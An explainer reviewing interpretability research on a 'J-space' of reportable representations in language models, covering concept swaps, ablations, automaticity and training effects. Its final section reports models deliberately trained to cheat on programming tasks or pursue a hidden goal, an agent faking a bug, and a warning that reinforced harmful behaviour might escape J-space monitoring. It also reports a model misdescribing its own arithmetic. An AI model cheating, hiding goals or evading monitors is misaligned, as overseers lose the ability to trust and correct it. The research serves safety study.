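In *Layer-Order Inversion*, by contrast, the final answer to a four-link question became readable long before the first intermediate fact. The models and questions were different, but the tool used to read the layers may also matter. The tuned lens, an older tool, is trained to predict a model's output from each layer. On a question with "Mars" as an unspoken step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network onward, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

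### When the same information is used in different ways

To find tasks that bypass the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues kept the text the same and changed what the model had to do with it. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose language was obvious but never named. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
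| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The researchers had inserted a French sentence for the last task, and the model still noticed it. Results were similar across eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, so its presence there did not reliably indicate whether the model was using it.

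The researchers made this swap only in the question, not in the passage, so the model might have continued in Spanish by using reportable representations of Spanish in the passage. But the same passage was available when the model named a French author, so the tasks must at least differ in what they rely on.

In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires keeping track of how long each line is. It broke its lines in about the right place without any numbers appearing in its J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more points in the text, although in this case the model never wrote a number.

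The researchers then swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties throughout the text. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks did not move, and the same pattern held across eleven passages. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence, because a swap can have almost no effect when neither number is in the J-space. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly with no number there, so it must have been tracking their length in some other form.

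Skilled typists similarly slow down after errors that they do not report. But experimenters have to ask a typist what she noticed, and the question can change what she attends to. The researchers could inspect the model's J-space during the routine task without asking it anything. If they had only asked, they would have got a correct count each time and might have concluded that the count was reportable all along. The model may also work out the length again in a different way when asked, rather than making its usual count reportable.

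### What a model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's contents at once. At every token, they deleted the ten most active word directions across a range of layers, sparing words the model was about to say. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks:

| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a text, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
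| Large | Two-step questions, analogies, trivia, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher |
| Smaller with written steps than without | Grade-school math problems |

When the researchers removed words from the widest range of layers, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. On the tasks in the second row, it did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. Most predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

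Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the things a model can do without its J-space. The trivia results complicate this, because answering trivia also requires recalling facts. Every task in the first row lets the model choose from a few possible answers, as on a multiple-choice exam, or copy one from the text, while every task in the second requires it to produce the answer, as with trivia. Removing the J-space may therefore harm the production of answers as well as reasoning. The researchers spared only the words the model was about to output, so they could still have deleted a word it would need later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line.

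The math results are evidence that producing text is not the whole explanation. A model that writes out its steps produces more text than one that answers directly, yet the removal harmed it less. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held. If they are right, training a model to stop writing its steps could make it depend more on its reportable representations, at least at first.

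### Defining automaticity without practice

The researchers suggest that one could call a task automatic for a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. They acknowledge that this matches human automaticity only partly. Their definition leaves out practice, effort and speed. Speed would be of little use as a criterion because a standard model runs through the same number of layers for every token, however familiar the task.

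If "automatic" means "independent of the J-space", then automatic tasks bypass the J-space by definition. This definition is convenient as a label, but researchers cannot use it to test whether practice makes processing less reportable. Langer and Imber's experiment with the letter code had the same weakness. To test the claim, researchers would need a separate measure of practice, such as how often a task appeared in the model's training.

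Gurnee and colleagues also say that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. Their best guess is that a model needs it when the context determines what to do with an intermediate result. For example, the model might have to use "France" to find a capital, a language or a continent. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed all three answers to China's. But across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded on 76 of 192 trials. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

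The failures may occur because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in a reportable form that the J-lens does not capture. The J-lens has one direction per token, so it misses many concepts whose names take more than one token. When Sonnet 4.5 needed "photosynthesis" as an unspoken step, the J-lens showed only "phot".

The researchers therefore made a second tool, which covers whole words. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven while the model was identifying the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the first tokens of the two names with the J-lens did not change the answer this way. Someone with only the J-lens might have concluded that the model answered the question without using its reportable representations.

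### How a model explains its own addition

A language model may be unable to report the process that produced an intermediate result, even when it can report the result itself. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was about 92, while another computed from the 6 and the 9 that its last digit was 5. Together these led to 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

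The model said it had used the schoolbook method of addition, but it had used a different one. Its training text contains many explanations of the schoolbook method and presumably none of the method it used. It seems to have learned to add and to explain addition as two separate skills. Checking the arithmetic in its explanation would not have revealed the error, because the arithmetic was correct.

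The J-space results for Opus 4.5 are compatible with this. The J-lens showed 21 and then 42, but it did not show how 4 and 17 became 21. If we applied Moors's standard for a conscious process to access in a model, a chain of reportable results would not meet it, because the transitions between the results could still be hidden, as they are for people who do alphabet arithmetic.

### Comparing the J-space with a human workspace

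Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired much of the research. The two exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the research was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Their commentary is therefore expert criticism from people who influenced the work, and it is no substitute for independent replication.

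According to global workspace theory, the human workspace has limited capacity, and information enters it suddenly. Gurnee and colleagues looked for both features in language models. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, its J-space contained only about six of the words it had read so far, and a single layer contained one or two. The model could think about two concepts at once while copying a sentence, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem in its J-space while keeping another concept there. This loosely resembles the interference between two tasks in people, although the model can also look back at anything earlier in the text, which people cannot do with their own past thoughts.

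To test for sudden entry, Gurnee and colleagues ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the representations of two countries. In the early layers, the model's activity followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was close to the activity for one country or the other. The J-space began to show meaningful content at about the same depth. The researchers are unsure whether this is the same kind of competition that workspace theorists describe in the brain.

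A clearer difference is that brain areas send signals back and forth, while a standard language model passes information through its layers once per token. Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether this matters in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* by repeating the experiments on models that reuse their layers. Ouro runs through its 48 layers four times for each token, and Huginn repeats a block of four layers 16 times. They compared both with a standard model, Qwen3.6-27B.

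All three models had reportable representations that affected their answers. In Qwen, swapping a concept changed the answer as predicted on 42% of trials, close to the 40% in the original experiment. When Wang and Reid removed the ten strongest directions, Qwen kept 64% of the answers it had previously got right, Huginn kept 4%, and Ouro kept none. Qwen kept 97% when they removed random word directions instead.

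The evidence on routine tasks is weaker. In the language experiment, the researchers measured how readable the name of the language was when a task required it and when it did not, but they did not swap it. The name was more readable in all three models when it was needed, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 it had been about equally readable either way and only its effect had differed. The counting experiment reproduced the original pattern only in Ouro. In the other two models, the count was barely readable even when the researchers asked for it, so the experiment could not show whether a routine task bypasses it.

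Wang and Reid also argue that the J-lens cannot detect information that a model holds but is not using to choose its next token. If so, an apparently empty J-space would be weak evidence that a model has nothing to report. But the lens can detect at least some such information. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in its J-space in the middle of the word "crookedly".

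In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show mathematically that the lens finds representations more easily along directions in which a small change grows and has consistent effects across the model's possible states. They tested the theory on a small network and on an ideal statistical predictor, and they take no position on whether such directions form a workspace. Their result is another reason to be cautious about concluding that a computation bypasses the J-space, because it might only seem to do so when the effects of its representations vary too much between contexts.

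These findings do not settle whether language models have experiences. Gurnee and colleagues study access and take no position on how it relates to subjective experience. When they removed part of a model's J-space, the model described its own processing in a more detached, mechanical way. But its descriptions of other people's experiences also changed, including one of someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help a model write about experience in general, which is not evidence that the model has any. *J-Space*, an independent explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

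### Following a skill through training

Baars's claim is about how a single skill changes with practice, but the experiments on bypassing compare different tasks in a fully trained model. The tasks that bypass the J-space may therefore always have done so. Nothing suggests, for example, that Sonnet 4.5 once used the J-space to count characters and later stopped.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several versions of one model that researchers had deliberately taught to cheat. The model first learned from documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then learned to cheat often through reinforcement learning, and finally had safety training. The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in its J-space as it began to answer. A version trained without the documents or reinforcement learning had almost none.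 The words were already common after training on the documents, became more common after reinforcement learning, and became less common after safety training.

In this case, reinforcing a behavior strengthened its traces in the J-space, whereas we would expect weaker traces if practice always made behavior less reportable. But the words may reflect a general disposition to deceive, so we can't infer much from them about whether the individual steps of cheating became more or less reportable.

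Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior could become automatic after enough reinforcement and no longer appear in the J-space. They base this warning on the routine tasks that bypass the J-space. Signs of such behavior still appeared there in the cheating model and in another model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The warning is reasonable for anyone who wants to monitor a model through its J-space, but it remains a conjecture about what longer training would do.

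What a model practices putting into words may also affect which concepts it represents in reportable form. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask. They then tested it without interruptions. In situations where an agent had faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in its J-space. Deleting the directions for these and related words raised the score to 0.22. Like the teachers in Baars's example, the model had practiced giving explanations, and the concepts in them became more available even when nobody asked for an explanation.

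Training can also make a concept reportable when it is not needed. Wang and Reid compared Ouro with a version trained further on about 8.3 million examples of math, code, science and chat. In the original, the name of a passage's language was more readable when the task required it. After the extra training, it was fully readable whether or not the task required it. This is a single comparison, and the training covered many skills at once, so they treat the result only as a lead.

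A better test would follow one calculation while training removes its written steps. For example, a model might multiply 12 by 34 by writing 48 and 360 before adding them. At each stage of training, researchers could look for 48 in the J-space and swap it for 58. If the model had started computing that step in its J-space instead of writing it, the swap should change the answer from 408 to 418. They could then keep training and see whether 48 disappears from the J-space too.

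If 48 did disappear from the J-space with practice, researchers would need to find out whether the model still calculated it in another form. For example, they could look for a representation of 48 outside the J-space and test whether changing it changed the answer by the right amount. They would also have to check that a better lens could not read that representation as a word. If both checks succeeded, practice would have made the step unreportable even though the model still performed it. If the model had switched to adding columns of digits instead, it would no longer be calculating 48 at all.
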